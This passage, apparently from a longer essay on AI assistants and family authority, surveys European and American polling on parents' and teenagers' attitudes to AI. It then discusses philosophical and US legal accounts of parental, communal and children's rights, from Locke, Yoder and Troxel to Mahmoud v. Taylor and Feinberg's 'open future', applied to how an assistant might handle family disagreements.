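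Neither parents nor teenagers in Europe have much faith in AI companies. In a survey by Della Volpe and colleagues, only 8 per cent of parents and 27 per cent of teenagers were confident that these companies put teenagers' safety first. Eighty-eight per cent of parents and 81 per cent of teenagers would require labels on AI-generated content, and most people in both groups would hold companies accountable for serious harm. Sixty-eight per cent of teenagers even supported age checks that would affect their own access.

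Some of this agreement may come from how the questions were worded. Common Sense Media campaigns for such laws. The European survey asked parents to choose between strong laws that force companies to make AI safe and governments that trust companies to innovate responsibly. Seventy-seven per cent chose the laws, but anyone who wanted mild rules would have had to choose them too. The low confidence in companies does not depend on that choice. But a mother and daughter who both distrust OpenAI may still disagree about whether the mother should be able to see the daughter's chats.

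Parents and teenagers also tend to agree about schools. In the European survey, 71 per cent of teenagers and 66 per cent of parents thought schools should teach responsible use of AI, and even larger majorities thought young people need to learn to think critically without it.

### Worried teenagers and relaxed parents

On average, children are keener on AI than parents are. In the four European countries, 59 per cent of teenagers expected AI to help society in the long term, compared with 40 per cent of parents. But countries differ widely. Della Volpe and colleagues asked about six possible harms, such as false information and misuse of personal data, and averaged the shares of people who were concerned about each. Polish teenagers were about as worried as Danish parents, with averages of 77 and 78 per cent. Dutch parents were 29 points more worried than Dutch teenagers, whereas the gap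 in Poland was 11 points.

Teenagers' hopes for AI also vary by country. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that 77 per cent of Spanish teenagers but only 48 per cent of Dutch ones expected AI to help society in the long term. Each national group had only about 135 people, so either percentage could be off by about eight points, but that would not account for the 29-point difference.

Young people who use AI a lot are not always enthusiastic about it. In Common Sense Media's census, 86 per cent of American children used AI in some form, but only 26 per cent expected its effects on their lives over the next few years to be mostly positive. Fourteen per cent expected mostly negative effects, and about half expected an equal mix of both. In 2025 Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked Americans aged roughly 13 to 28 how AI made them feel. About four in ten said anxious, slightly fewer said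 excited, and about one in five said angry. In Britain, four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit", according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025).

Many teenagers share their parents' worries about learning and work. Klein reports that 62 per cent of American teenagers and 70 per cent of parents worried that AI might make children less creative. About half of the teenagers expected AI to make it harder for them to find a job.

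Boys and girls also differ in their views of AI. McClain and colleagues found that the two groups used chatbots at similar rates, but 41 per cent of boys and 30 per cent of girls expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* reports that 46 per cent of American boys and 33 per cent of girls surveyed thought a chatbot could serve as a friend. A brother and sister could therefore disagree about AI as much as either disagrees with their parents.

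Parents are not always wary of AI. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation that runs surveys in many countries, found that 54.5 per cent of parents used AI companions, compared with 42.2 per cent of people without children. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that parents were also less strict about children's use of AI than people without children. These findings suggest that having children does not in itself make people hostile to AI, and that some apparent parental caution may be common to adults in general.

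Circumstances can also affect what parents accept. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of parents with household incomes under $30,000 were comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 18 per cent of those with household incomes of $75,000 or more. Poorer parents may value human support just as highly but find it harder to pay for a therapist, so an assistant could be wrong to infer from their answer that their values differ.

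### Whether the difference will last

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so researchers have had only a few years to observe how people's views of AI change. As with same-sex marriage, a difference between young and old at one moment could come from age or from year of birth. Here it could also come from the different positions of parents and children. The surveys asked parents to judge something done by children they are responsible for, and asked children to judge something they and their friends do. Today's fifteen-year-olds may take their parents' view when they have children that age.

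Pew found that parents under 50 were about as comfortable with AI helping with schoolwork as parents of 50 or over (59 and 56 per cent). This is a reason to doubt that year of birth fully explains the disagreement between parents and children. If people born later were steadily more accepting, the younger parents should have been noticeably closer to the teenagers. But nearly all of these parents left school before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so the result doesn't rule out a sharp break between them and their children.

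Common Sense Media plans to repeat its census with new groups of children, which will show whether twelve-year-olds in 2029 think differently from twelve-year-olds in 2026. To learn whether the children of 2026 keep their views, researchers would have to interview them again as adults, ideally once some are parents, because a child who was twelve in 2026 will be too old for the census by 2032.

AI is also changing much faster than marriage or religion. A mother who disapproved of chatbots in 2023 because they made up facts may have dropped that objection since, or she may have a stronger one now that an assistant can do a whole term's coursework. Her values need not have changed in either case, but a survey that recorded only how much she approved would count both as changes of attitude.

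### The developer's interest

If Nadia asks an assistant whether her parents' religion is true, its developer has little to gain from either answer. The developer has much more at stake when she asks whether to use AI for her essays. The assistant is then advising on its own use, and Nadia will probably use it more if she wins the argument with her mother. A tutor paid by the hour has a similar conflict of interest when a pupil asks whether she needs more lessons.

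Children are a considerable market for AI companies. In Common Sense Media's census, 40 per cent of children named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and 24 per cent named one of Google's products. Among those who used AI, 85 per cent had used it for schoolwork. A teenager who learns to begin every essay with an assistant may go on doing so as a paying adult. The researcher Franke Föyen told Reuters that general-purpose AI systems were designed for engagement and that companies' goals might not fit the needs of people who want mental-health care (*Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, Marianas Variety). Schoolwork raises a similar worry, because an assistant that pleases a pupil quickly may not teach her as well as it could.

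But the developer doesn't gain from everything a child wants. Parents often pay for the account, and angry parents can cancel it or vote for stricter laws. The developer may profit most if Nadia keeps using the assistant in a way her mother will tolerate. A study mode that gives hints could make that possible and also be good for Nadia. These incentives are a reason to check an assistant's advice about AI, but they don't prove that the advice is slanted or that Nadia's mother is right.

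In a survey of about a thousand people in 70 countries, CIP found that people trusted AI companions more than almost any institution but did not trust their developers. Someone who trusts a chatbot but not its developer may overlook that the developer trained the chatbot and wrote its rules.

Suppose that, in the ESSAY case, Nadia asks the assistant whether her mother is right to call its help cheating. A teacher at another school could simply answer, because the teacher has nothing to sell. To be as fair, the assistant would first have to tell Nadia that the company behind it benefits when she uses it, so she should not treat it as a neutral judge of whether to use it.

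The assistant would also have to separate the school's rule from Nadia's mother's objection. If the school allows help with drafting, Nadia isn't breaking its rules, but her mother may mean that the essay won't be Nadia's own work or that Nadia will learn less from it. The assistant should also mention that it knows about the rule only from Nadia. She could easily be mistaken, because 35 per cent of the American teenagers in *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* didn't know or understand their school's rules on AI, and 28 per cent said the rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher.

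Common Sense Media found that 66 per cent of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork thought it helped them understand the work, but 39 per cent felt they were missing out on learning and 38 per cent said they came up with fewer ideas of their own. These are only teenagers' impressions, but Common Sense Media also cites a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students' learning suffered when they used a general-purpose chatbot. They did better with a version designed to tutor them. This evidence gives some support to Nadia's mother if she is worried about learning, but it doesn't show that every kind of help is harmful, and it can't settle whether accepting help is dishonest.

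Finally, a disinterested adviser would mention ways to get help with less AI or none. Nadia could write the draft herself and then ask for comments, or take her outline to a teacher. An assistant that left these out would be favouring its developer even if everything it said was true.

Disclosure may not be enough. In 2005 the economists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published experiments in which advisers gained when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. When the advisers disclosed this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An AI model might not exaggerate more after disclosing a bias, but Nadia might well discount its advice too little.

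Developers could also test the model's advice. They could ask it about a girl whose older cousin offers to help draft her essays for a fee, with the school's permission but against her mother's wishes. If the model advises her to write her own first draft but advises Nadia to go ahead with the assistant, the developer should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in how much of the work the cousin and the assistant would do. Developers could repeat the test with the mother asking, since she and Nadia should get the same facts about learning and the same warning about who profits.

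## What parents and communities are entitled to decide

An assistant could give Nadia fair advice about her essay and still not know whether her mother's objection should settle the matter. That depends on parental authority, the standing to make decisions for a child that others must respect even when they would decide differently. If a mother wants her son in bed by eight, his grandmother should put him to bed at eight when she babysits, even if she thinks nine would do no harm. Deference means acting on the mother's decision because it is hers to make, and the grandmother can do that without changing her mind.

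Authority is different from influence, expertise and ownership, though they are easy to confuse. Parents can influence their children's politics for decades after losing any authority over them. If a mother knows that her son has nightmares when he stays up late, other people have a reason to believe her about his bedtime. Her authority also gives them a reason to comply with her decision, even when she is mistaken. Owning an account determines who pays for it and who can change its settings. Nadia's aunt manages Nadia's grandmother's account, but that gives the aunt no more say over the grandmother's giving than paying her phone bill would.

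### Why parents should have authority at all

John Locke gave the best-known account of parental authority in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that children lack the reason they need to govern themselves, so somebody has to decide for them. Parents have a duty to care for the children they bring into the world, and they can't do that without some power over them. They hold that power in trust, for the child's benefit and only until the child can reason. Locke compared it to swaddling clothes, which children outgrow, and he thought a father who stopped caring for his children lost that power.

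The idea of a trust explains why someone must decide for the child, but not obviously why that should be the parent when somebody else would do it better. Locke replied that nature makes parents tender towards their own children, which is usually true. The harder problem is that people disagree about what benefits a child. A Baptist father and an atheist uncle can both sincerely claim to be acting for a boy's good, and the idea of a trust doesn't settle whose view of what is good for him to use.

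In *Family Values* (2014), Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift also count the parents' own interest. They argue that children need a close and lasting relationship with an adult who loves them and has charge of them. Many adults need this relationship too, because raising a child contributes something to their lives that friendship or marriage can't replace. The relationship requires some privacy and discretion, since parents couldn't be close to a child if they needed official approval for every bedtime story. They conclude that parents have a right to only as much authority as the relationship needs.

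Brighouse and Swift think a father may take his daughter to the mosque and tell her what he believes, because people who love each other share what they care about. But they deny that he has a right to try to make her a Muslim where their closeness doesn't depend on it, and they expect parents to help children learn to judge for themselves. Many religious parents would answer that they can't separate sharing their faith from passing it on. They see passing it on as the most loving thing they do, and think a father who has to hold back what matters most to him is already a little distant from his child.

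In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), William Galston argues that liberty includes being able to live by your deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning. For most parents, a large part of this is raising their children in line with those beliefs, so a government that prevents it takes away much of their freedom and needs a strong reason. But a child is a separate person, and a vegetarian's freedom to live by his convictions doesn't include making his neighbour give up meat. Galston partly accepts this objection, and says that parents may not raise children in a way that leaves them unable to live by beliefs of their own. His argument therefore supports parents more strongly against outside interference than against a son or daughter who disagrees with them.

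Matthew Clayton thinks all this allows parents too much. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he begins with governments, whose power needs special justification because it is coercive, hard to escape and able to shape a whole life. Many liberals conclude that a government shouldn't use that power to promote a comprehensive doctrine, John Rawls's term for a general view, such as a religion, of what makes life worth living. Clayton points out that parents' power over children has the same three features, so he concludes that parents may teach honesty and fairness but may not enrol a child in a comprehensive doctrine, for example by baptism, even if the child later approves.

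However, a government can stay out of religion because families and churches teach it. If parents stayed out of it too, children would pick up their ideas of a good life from friends, advertisers and perhaps an assistant, and none of these is neutral. A small child also needs some settled way of living, with meals, songs and holidays, before she can compare it with others. Clayton can reply that a child can live alongside her parents' religion without being enrolled in it, though for a three-year-old the difference is slight.

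Clayton's comparison with the state still gives parents a serious reason for restraint. It is a much less convincing reason for other people to enforce that restraint, because anyone who stopped the baptism would be exercising power over the family on behalf of a view that most religious people reject. One can also agree with Clayton that a father chooses wrongly and still think the father has the right to choose.

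### How American law defers to parents

In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a teacher who had taught a ten-year-old to read in German, and recognised a parent's right to control a child's education. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, it struck down an Oregon law that made nearly all children between eight and sixteen attend public schools. The Court wrote that a child is "not the mere creature of the state", a phrase quoted in the Oregon Encyclopedia's entry on the case. Oregon could still inspect private schools and set standards for them.

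In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what parents and guardians may let children do for their religion. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, had custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. One December evening, she let Betty offer religious magazines on a street in Brockton until a quarter to nine. Massachusetts convicted Prince under its child labour laws, and the Court upheld the conviction, although Betty wanted to preach and Prince believed the girl had a God-given right to do so. The majority reasoned that adults may become martyrs themselves but may not "make martyrs of their children" who are too young to choose. It confined its ruling to preaching in public places and did not restrict other religious training. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he saw no proof that Betty had been in any grave or immediate danger.

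The U.S. Supreme Court case *Troxel v. Granville* (2000) began after Jenifer and Gary Troxel's son died and they wanted his two daughters to stay with them for two weekends a month and two weeks each summer. The girls' mother, Tommie Granville, offered one day a month. A Washington State judge ordered one weekend a month, a week in the summer and four hours on each grandparent's birthday. He thought such visits were normally good for children and said he had enjoyed staying with his own grandparents.

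Six of the nine justices sided with Granville. Four of them, in the main opinion, presumed that a fit parent, one who cares adequately for her children, acts in their best interests. They wrote that a court reviewing her decision must give it "at least some special weight". They did not say how much, or decide whether a state must show harm to the child before overriding her.

The judge had heard nothing against the mother, so he relied on his own upbringing. An assistant in his position could easily make the same mistake by relying on its training.

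The U.S. Supreme Court considerably expanded parents' rights against public schools in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children aged roughly five to eleven. At first its schools told parents when teachers would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. In 2023 the school board ended both practices, saying the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. A group of parents, including Muslims and Catholics, sued.

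The Court held, by six votes to three, that the parents would probably win, and that until the case ended the board should warn them before using the books and let their children leave. Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, argued that the books did more than mention same-sex marriage. In *Prince & Knight*, a whole kingdom celebrates the wedding of two men, and Alito thought a small child would take that as a moral lesson. The board had also given teachers suggested replies. If a child said that someone born a girl couldn't be a boy, the suggested reply was to call the comment "hurtful". Alito wrote that courts should consider how old the children are, and whether a school presents its material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to the family's religion and pressures children to conform.

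Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent relies on distinguishing exposure from coercion. She argued that encountering an idea that contradicts your religion doesn't stop you practising your faith. The board's policy was that nobody would ask pupils to change how they felt. She quoted another of the suggested replies, for a child who says that being gay is wrong in her religion. The teacher would tell her that he understood this was her belief, that not everyone shared it and that people could still treat one another with respect. Sotomayor also feared that the majority's test would let parents challenge almost anything a school does.

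Both opinions reject forcing a child to declare a belief, and Sotomayor accepted that ridiculing a child's religion could easily amount to coercion. The opinions differ on whether a cheerful story, read aloud by a trusted teacher in a compulsory class, puts pressure on a child. It probably does at age five, when many children assume that whatever a teacher approves of is right, but this is less clear at age eleven.

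The parents won a right to withdraw their own children, and the other pupils could keep reading the books. K-12 Dive reports that the case settled for $1.5 million in February 2026.

A month later, in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to what schools tell parents. California policies required school staff to get a child's consent before telling parents that the child was living as another gender at school. One couple learned from a doctor, after their daughter had attempted suicide, that she was living as a boy. The Court let an order protecting parents who object to the policies take effect while the appeal continues. It thought the policies probably violated the parents' religious freedom and their general right to direct a child's upbringing, which includes taking part in decisions about mental health. California could still withhold the information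 from parents who would abuse the child.

Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had settled a difficult question within weeks, on thin briefs and without hearing oral argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett replied that the ruling was only a preliminary judgement of who was likely to win. Keaveney (2026) writes in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents* that the ruling makes the law on both religious freedom and due process more uncertain.

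### Which reasons for deference apply to a developer

All of these rights restrict governments. The First Amendment limits Congress and the Fourteenth limits the states, so they bind school boards and judges but not OpenAI. A father can't use *Mahmoud* to sue the company for ChatGPT telling his son that two men can marry. He might have a case against a public school that required the class to learn from ChatGPT, because the school would be responsible for the lesson. A state law that required developers to hide certain things from parents could face a challenge too. Otherwise, American constitutional law lets developers choose whether to defer to parents.

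The reasons behind the law may still apply. In *Pierce*, the Court feared a government that would standardise children by making them all learn from its own teachers. A developer cannot force children to use its assistant, and a family that dislikes one assistant can switch to another or use none. But more children use ChatGPT than any school board has ever taught. If it nudged all of them towards one view of religion or sex, it could make them more alike than Oregon's law would have done. This is a good reason for a developer not to promote its own outlook, but a weak reason to obey each parent, because an assistant can avoid promoting the developer's views without promoting the parent's instead.

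The presumption in *Troxel* rests on parents' experience and affection, and the argument for deferring to parents is at least as strong for an AI assistant as for a court. The Washington judge heard from both sides, while an assistant usually hears from one person for a few minutes and can't check what it is told. It has never met the child and won't be there if its advice turns out badly. So when a mother says her son isn't ready for a certain film, the assistant should normally take her word for it.

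A mother's knowledge of her son is relevant only to some questions, such as what frightens him or how he learns. It is not evidence about whether God exists. The presumption in favor of parents also applies only to fit parents. A court can hear evidence that a parent is unfit, but an assistant has to guess from the conversation. It should presume that a parent is fit, as courts do, and be ready to abandon that presumption if there are signs of abuse.

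Parents are responsible for how a child's upbringing turns out. They feed the child, answer to the school and live with the consequences for decades, while an AI developer can withdraw its product. That is a reason to leave them the decisions that someone has to make and live with, such as whether a ten-year-old gets a phone. It applies less well to beliefs, since a child will live with her own view of religion for longer than her parents will.

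If Brighouse and Swift are right, an assistant should avoid coming between parent and child. It can suggest that a boy ask his father a question they would both enjoy discussing. The same argument counts against a father who leaves all the teaching to the assistant, because the closeness that justifies his authority comes from teaching the boy himself.

Galston's argument from liberty applies least to AI assistants. A father whose assistant won't help can still teach his son without it. Sotomayor argued similarly in *Mahmoud* that religious freedom limits what the government may do to people but doesn't entitle them to its help with their children's spiritual development. A developer's refusal burdens parents even less than a government's. Still, it would be unfair to help a secular mother write a lesson on humanism but refuse a Hindu mother who wants one on the *Gita*. A developer that offers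 help with upbringing should offer it on the same terms to families whose values it dislikes.

For these reasons, a parent can expect an assistant to give considerable weight to her decisions about her own child, though not always to obey them. She can also expect it to help her as readily as it helps other parents, and not to campaign against her. But she can't expect it to tell her child falsehoods, and she can't decide what it tells other people's children, just as the Maryland parents couldn't take the storybooks away from the rest of the class.

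### The Amish and the right to leave

Parents usually get the values they hope to pass on from a congregation or a people. That community may depend on the next generation for its survival and may want a say in how parents raise their children. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, who belonged to Amish churches, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. The Amish try to live apart from the modern world, mostly by farming, and join the church as adults through baptism. They accepted elementary schooling because they believed everyone needs to be able to read the Bible and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it would teach their children to compete and to admire worldly success, and would take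 them away from the community during the years when they had to learn its work and grow in its faith. The fathers proposed a compromise that Pennsylvania already allowed, in which the children would attend an Amish vocational school for three hours a week. Wisconsin refused, and a court fined each father five dollars.

The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger found that Amish religion and daily life were inseparable and that compulsory high school threatened both. He thought one or two more years of school would achieve little in return, since the Amish already trained their teenagers well for the life they were expected to lead, supported themselves and obeyed the law. Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the community unprepared for life outside it. Burger called this speculative and saw no reason why hard-working people with farming skills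 would become a burden on anyone.

The ruling was narrow. Burger said that probably few other religious groups could prove as much as the Amish had. He also excluded anyone whose reasons were not religious, and gave the example of Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond because he rejected the values of his time. That distinction may have merit in constitutional law, but a developer has no reason to copy it, because an atheist family's convictions can be as deep as an Amish family's.

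Justice Byron White joined the majority but thought the question was close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers, and that the state could properly prepare them for a life other than the one they grew up in. He would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling.

Justice William Douglas dissented as to two of the three fathers because their children, Barbara Miller, fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy, fourteen, had not testified about their own views. He agreed with the Court about the third father, whose daughter Frieda Yoder, also fifteen, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school. Excusing the other two fathers, he argued, would impose their idea of religious duty on children who might be mature enough to have their own. If either child wanted to go to high school, the state might well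 be able to override the parents. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted parents and had never claimed that they were keeping unwilling children at home. It expressly left undecided what should happen if they were, so the case does not settle disagreements like Nadia's with her parents.

Douglas also cited a Pennsylvania church where 30 per cent of members had left the Amish, and other researchers' reports of rates of up to 50 per cent. Far fewer leave now. In 2013 Donald Kraybill and his colleagues estimated that around 85 per cent of children stay. But even at that rate, about three children in a class of twenty will live outside the community with an eighth-grade education, and nobody can predict which ones. A community's claim to bring up its own members is weaker for children who won't become members.

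Some philosophers think a right to leave is enough protection. Chandran Kukathas, in "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992), argues that a community has authority only because its members go along with it. It therefore has to let them leave, but outsiders have no right to demand much more of it. It needn't treat its members equally or teach them about other ways of life, as long as there is a wider society they can join. Someone who leaves may lose her family and livelihood, but Kukathas holds that her choice is still free. He also worries that a government with the power to reform every sect could do more damage than the sects do.

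Susan Moller Okin replied in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002) that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry younger, and grow up learning that their place is in the home. By the time a woman is free to leave, she may have no way of earning a living and no sense of who she is outside the group. She may also love her religion and want it to treat her better, which leaving would not achieve. The parents in Bangladesh who objected only to their daughter's phone fit Okin's description well.

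Kukathas's argument is plausible for adults, because people do give up a great deal to leave and outsiders do misjudge the groups they want to reform. But its main premise doesn't hold for children. A child never chose to join, and Nadia can't move out at fifteen. The right to leave can protect her only later, and only if she grows up able to use it. Galston, who otherwise gives communities wide latitude, says this requires knowing that other ways of life exist, being able to weigh them up, being free of anything like brainwashing, and having the skills to get by in at least one of them.

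An assistant can do a lot to meet the first two conditions. A girl with nobody else to ask can use it to learn what Quakers believe or how a nursing course works. But it can't pay her rent or make up for lost years of school. A community might also reply, with some justification, that the Amish objected mainly to the daily company of people with other values, and had little objection to facts. A friendly assistant that is always available to a teenager may be more like that company than like an encyclopedia. A community could fairly ask that the assistant not raise doubts nobody has brought up. But asking it to hide the alternatives from a member who wants to know about them would take away the right that Kukathas himself relies on.

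### Assistants built for believers

Some communities have their own AI assistants. Magisterium AI, from the technology company Longbeard, answers questions about Catholicism from a library of Church documents and cites the passages it uses. Ansari does something similar for Muslims, searching the Qur'an and collections of the Prophet's sayings.

The design largely determines what a doubting member hears. Magisterium AI's sources include the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which distinguishes refusing to believe from an involuntary difficulty in believing. A member who tells the system that he no longer believes may find that distinction a relief. He can also learn what the Church thinks of his doubt and where it says so. He is unlikely to get the best case for leaving, because the system draws on the writings of popes and councils, who didn't make that case.

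In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that exists to defend Catholic teaching against objections, launched Father Justin, an AI chatbot that appeared as an animated priest and answered questions aloud. A doubter who consulted it was therefore talking to an advocate. Within days, users reported that it had offered them absolution, which only a real priest can give, and had told one of them that Gatorade could be used for a baptism. Catholic Answers then stopped presenting it as a priest, removing the character's clerical collar and renaming it Justin. A community that wants an assistant to speak for it risks having its teaching misrepresented.

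Filters are blunter because they can block assistants entirely. Many strictly Orthodox Jews in Israel use "kosher" phones, which are approved by a rabbinical committee and have no open internet access, so people with doubts who have only such a phone can't ask an assistant about them. Critics have also accused the committee of blocking helplines, including some for abuse victims. If that is right, the filter goes beyond protecting a way of life and cuts people off from help, which neither parental nor communal authority justifies.

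An adult who knowingly picks a Catholic assistant has no grounds to complain when it gives Catholic answers, since he can switch to another. A twelve-year-old whose parents allow only that assistant can't switch, so its makers owe her more. They should tell her plainly whose views it gives, and if she asks, it should admit that other people disagree. It should also give her a crisis line number when she needs one, whatever her community thinks of her problem.

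### The lesson for an eight-year-old

In the LESSON case, a father wants a general-purpose assistant to teach his son the family's religion and leave out other views. Locke's theory would let him if he sincerely believes it is good for the boy. Galston's would too, as long as the boy grows up able to leave the religion. Brighouse and Swift would be happy for him to share his faith but uneasy about a programme designed to produce a believer. Clayton would allow lessons that explain the religion but object to any that teach the boy to follow it.

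The assistant should help. The boy is eight, his father has done nothing to suggest he is unfit, and a religious education is an ordinary thing for a parent to want. A developer that refused on Clayton's grounds would impose a disputed philosophical theory on a large share of its users. Leaving out other views is also normal in a lesson for a child this young, as when a Sunday-school teacher tells the story of Noah without discussing the geological evidence. If the assistant added objections the father hadn't asked for, it would undermine him in front of his son. An atheist who wants his daughter to learn why he thinks there are no gods, without the case for religion, should get the same help.

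Leaving something out is different from denying it. The assistant can explain the family's beliefs in their own words, and say "we believe" in a text the father will read aloud. When it talks to the boy directly, it should say "your family believes", because it doesn't belong to the family and he may not realise that. It shouldn't tell him that everyone agrees, or that people of other religions are wicked.

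Suppose the boy asks whether everybody believes this. The assistant can say no, that people believe different things, and that his father would be a good person to talk to about it. This is close to the reply that Montgomery County suggested for a child whose religion disapproves of being gay, though the positions are reversed. It acknowledges the family's belief and says truthfully that others differ, without going further. The father may object even to this. But he asked the assistant to leave other views out of a lesson, and his authority doesn't extend to having it answer his son's direct question with a falsehood.

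It would be better still if the assistant drafted the lessons and the father taught them. He could correct its mistakes, which seems wise after Father Justin, and the boy would learn the religion from someone who believes it.

The father's instruction should also be limited to the lessons. If it applied to his son's whole account, a general-purpose assistant would be filtering its answers without the boy knowing. If he asked about Buddhism for school next year, or about his own doubts at fifteen, he would get a strangely empty answer.

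## What children are entitled to decide as they grow

The boy in the LESSON case is eight, and his father may reasonably choose what goes into his religious lessons. By fifteen the boy will probably have his own views about them. At some age in between, others start to have reason to ask him as well as his father, and that age may differ from one decision to another.

Suppose a twelve-year-old girl wants to leave school and train full time as a gymnast. Her welfare is how well her life goes, including her health and friendships, whether or not she cares about them now. Her present wish is to train. Her capacity to decide is her ability to understand what full-time training involves and weigh it against what she would give up. She also has an interest in becoming an autonomous adult, someone who can run her own life for reasons she accepts. These can conflict. She may fully understand the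 choice and still choose badly, as adults are free to do. She could also enjoy her whole childhood and still be left at twenty with bad knees and no qualifications.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* distinguishes rights that protect a person's welfare from rights to choose, such as the right to practise a religion. A baby can have a right to health care before she can choose anything. Rights to choose make less sense for someone who can't yet take in information in an orderly way, hold stable beliefs or understand the consequences of each option. In the 1970s a few writers, including John Holt, wanted to give children all the rights of adults, but few philosophers go that far. Still, children gain the abilities needed to choose gradually, so it would be strange if they had no say in anything until they turned eighteen.

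### The adult a child will become

"The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, sorts rights into three classes. Adults and children share some, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults have others, such as the right to vote or to choose a religion. The rest belong mainly to children, and include rights to things children depend on adults for, like food and shelter, and what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. A right-in-trust is an adult's right to choose, which other people must save for the child until she is old enough to use it. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk there later. Feinberg called all the rights-in-trust together the child's right to an open future.

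This right can count against the child's own wishes, as it would if the gymnast's parents kept her in school at twelve to protect the choices she will have at twenty. It still leaves parents a good deal of influence. William Galston objected that families can't help shaping their children, but Murdoch (2014) replies in *Re-defining an Open Future* that Feinberg expected parents to pass on their values by example and teaching.

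Feinberg noticed that his argument seemed circular. Parents are supposed to protect the choices of the adult their child will become, but how they raise her partly determines who that adult will be. Whether they raise her to love farming or music, she will be glad of it. So they can't decide how to raise her by first finding out what the adult will want. She can't create her own character from nothing either, because she would already need a character to do it with.

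He answered that the circle never quite closes, because a child has a temperament from the beginning. At each stage, the self she already has helps form the next one, so she plays a growing part in shaping who she becomes. This is believable, and it gives parents a reason to notice what their particular child is like, but it doesn't settle how hard they may push against her temperament. Most people think parents should encourage a naturally shy boy to talk to strangers.

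In the Amish case, *Yoder*, Feinberg agreed with Justice White that two more years of school made little difference to the children and might be crucial to the survival of the sect. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent with such a right, since a pupil who leaves after the eighth grade may never go back, which would rule out everything that requires a degree. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom. He gives the example of Henry, whose parents let him roam the streets as soon as he can run. Nobody restricts Henry's choices, but without care and enlightenment he may grow up to be a skilled pickpocket.

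### Why no childhood keeps every option open

Claudia Mills, in *The child's right to an open future* (2003), questions whether anyone can keep a child's future open, and whether it would be good to try. A professional violinist has usually practised for hours a day since she was small, which left her less time for other pursuits such as gymnastics. Parents who let a child try a little of everything close off pursuits that need an early start. Religious upbringing involves a similar trade-off between belonging wholly to one faith and exploring several.

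Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three readings of that right. On the strong reading, parents must keep open every option that an adult might permissibly choose. On the moderate reading, they must leave the child a reasonable range of skills and options. On the weak reading, they need only let the child develop the capacity to choose. Millum argues that Feinberg's method leads to the strong reading, because it starts from everything adults have a right to do and gives no way to pick out the options that matter. But the strong reading is absurd. In one of Millum's examples, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and a father declines to have his baby daughter baptised. This permanently closes an option to her, but hardly anyone would say he has violated her rights.

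Millum also thinks Feinberg's legs example is misleading. He argues that maiming a baby is wrong because of what it does to her now, and would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. He adds that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child has made no autonomous decision yet, so there is none to respect. This last argument seems hasty. A father who promises his six-year-old daughter in marriage, and arranges things so that she can't refuse at eighteen, wrongs the woman she becomes.

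The moderate reading withstands these objections. A child should reach adulthood able to think for herself and with a reasonable range of lives to choose from, and her parents may share their beliefs with conviction as they raise her. But this reading gives no method for deciding which options belong in the range. *No right to an open future* (2025) concludes that people should stop talking about such a right and name the child's actual interests instead. That is good advice for an assistant. Almost everything a family does closes some option, so it is more useful to ask whether a choice would deprive the child of something she needs and could hardly get back, such as her schooling, health or chance to hear what other people think.

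Concentrating on the future adult can also make people overlook what the child values now. Millum discusses a case from the philosopher Mianna Lotz in which a child of atheists wants to go to a church meeting. Lotz thinks the parents should let her go, to keep her future open. Millum replies that the child's present values may deserve some respect, even if she isn't fully autonomous. If he is right, Nadia's doubts deserve some respect too, whatever she believes at thirty.

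### The Convention on the Rights of the Child

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) requires governments to respect parents' right to guide a child in using her rights, as long as their guidance fits her "evolving capacities". Parents should therefore direct her less as she becomes able to decide for herself. Article 12 entitles a child who can form her own views to express them on anything that affects her, and adults must give those views weight according to her age and maturity. This gives her a right to be heard, which Justice Douglas wanted for the Amish children, but not a right to decide.

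Under Article 13, a child may seek and receive ideas of all kinds, within legal limits that protect such things as other people's rights and public health. Article 14 protects her freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and again lets parents direct her in line with her evolving capacities. Article 16 protects her privacy and correspondence from arbitrary interference. Under Article 17, governments are to ensure she can get information from diverse sources and to encourage guidelines that protect her from harmful material.

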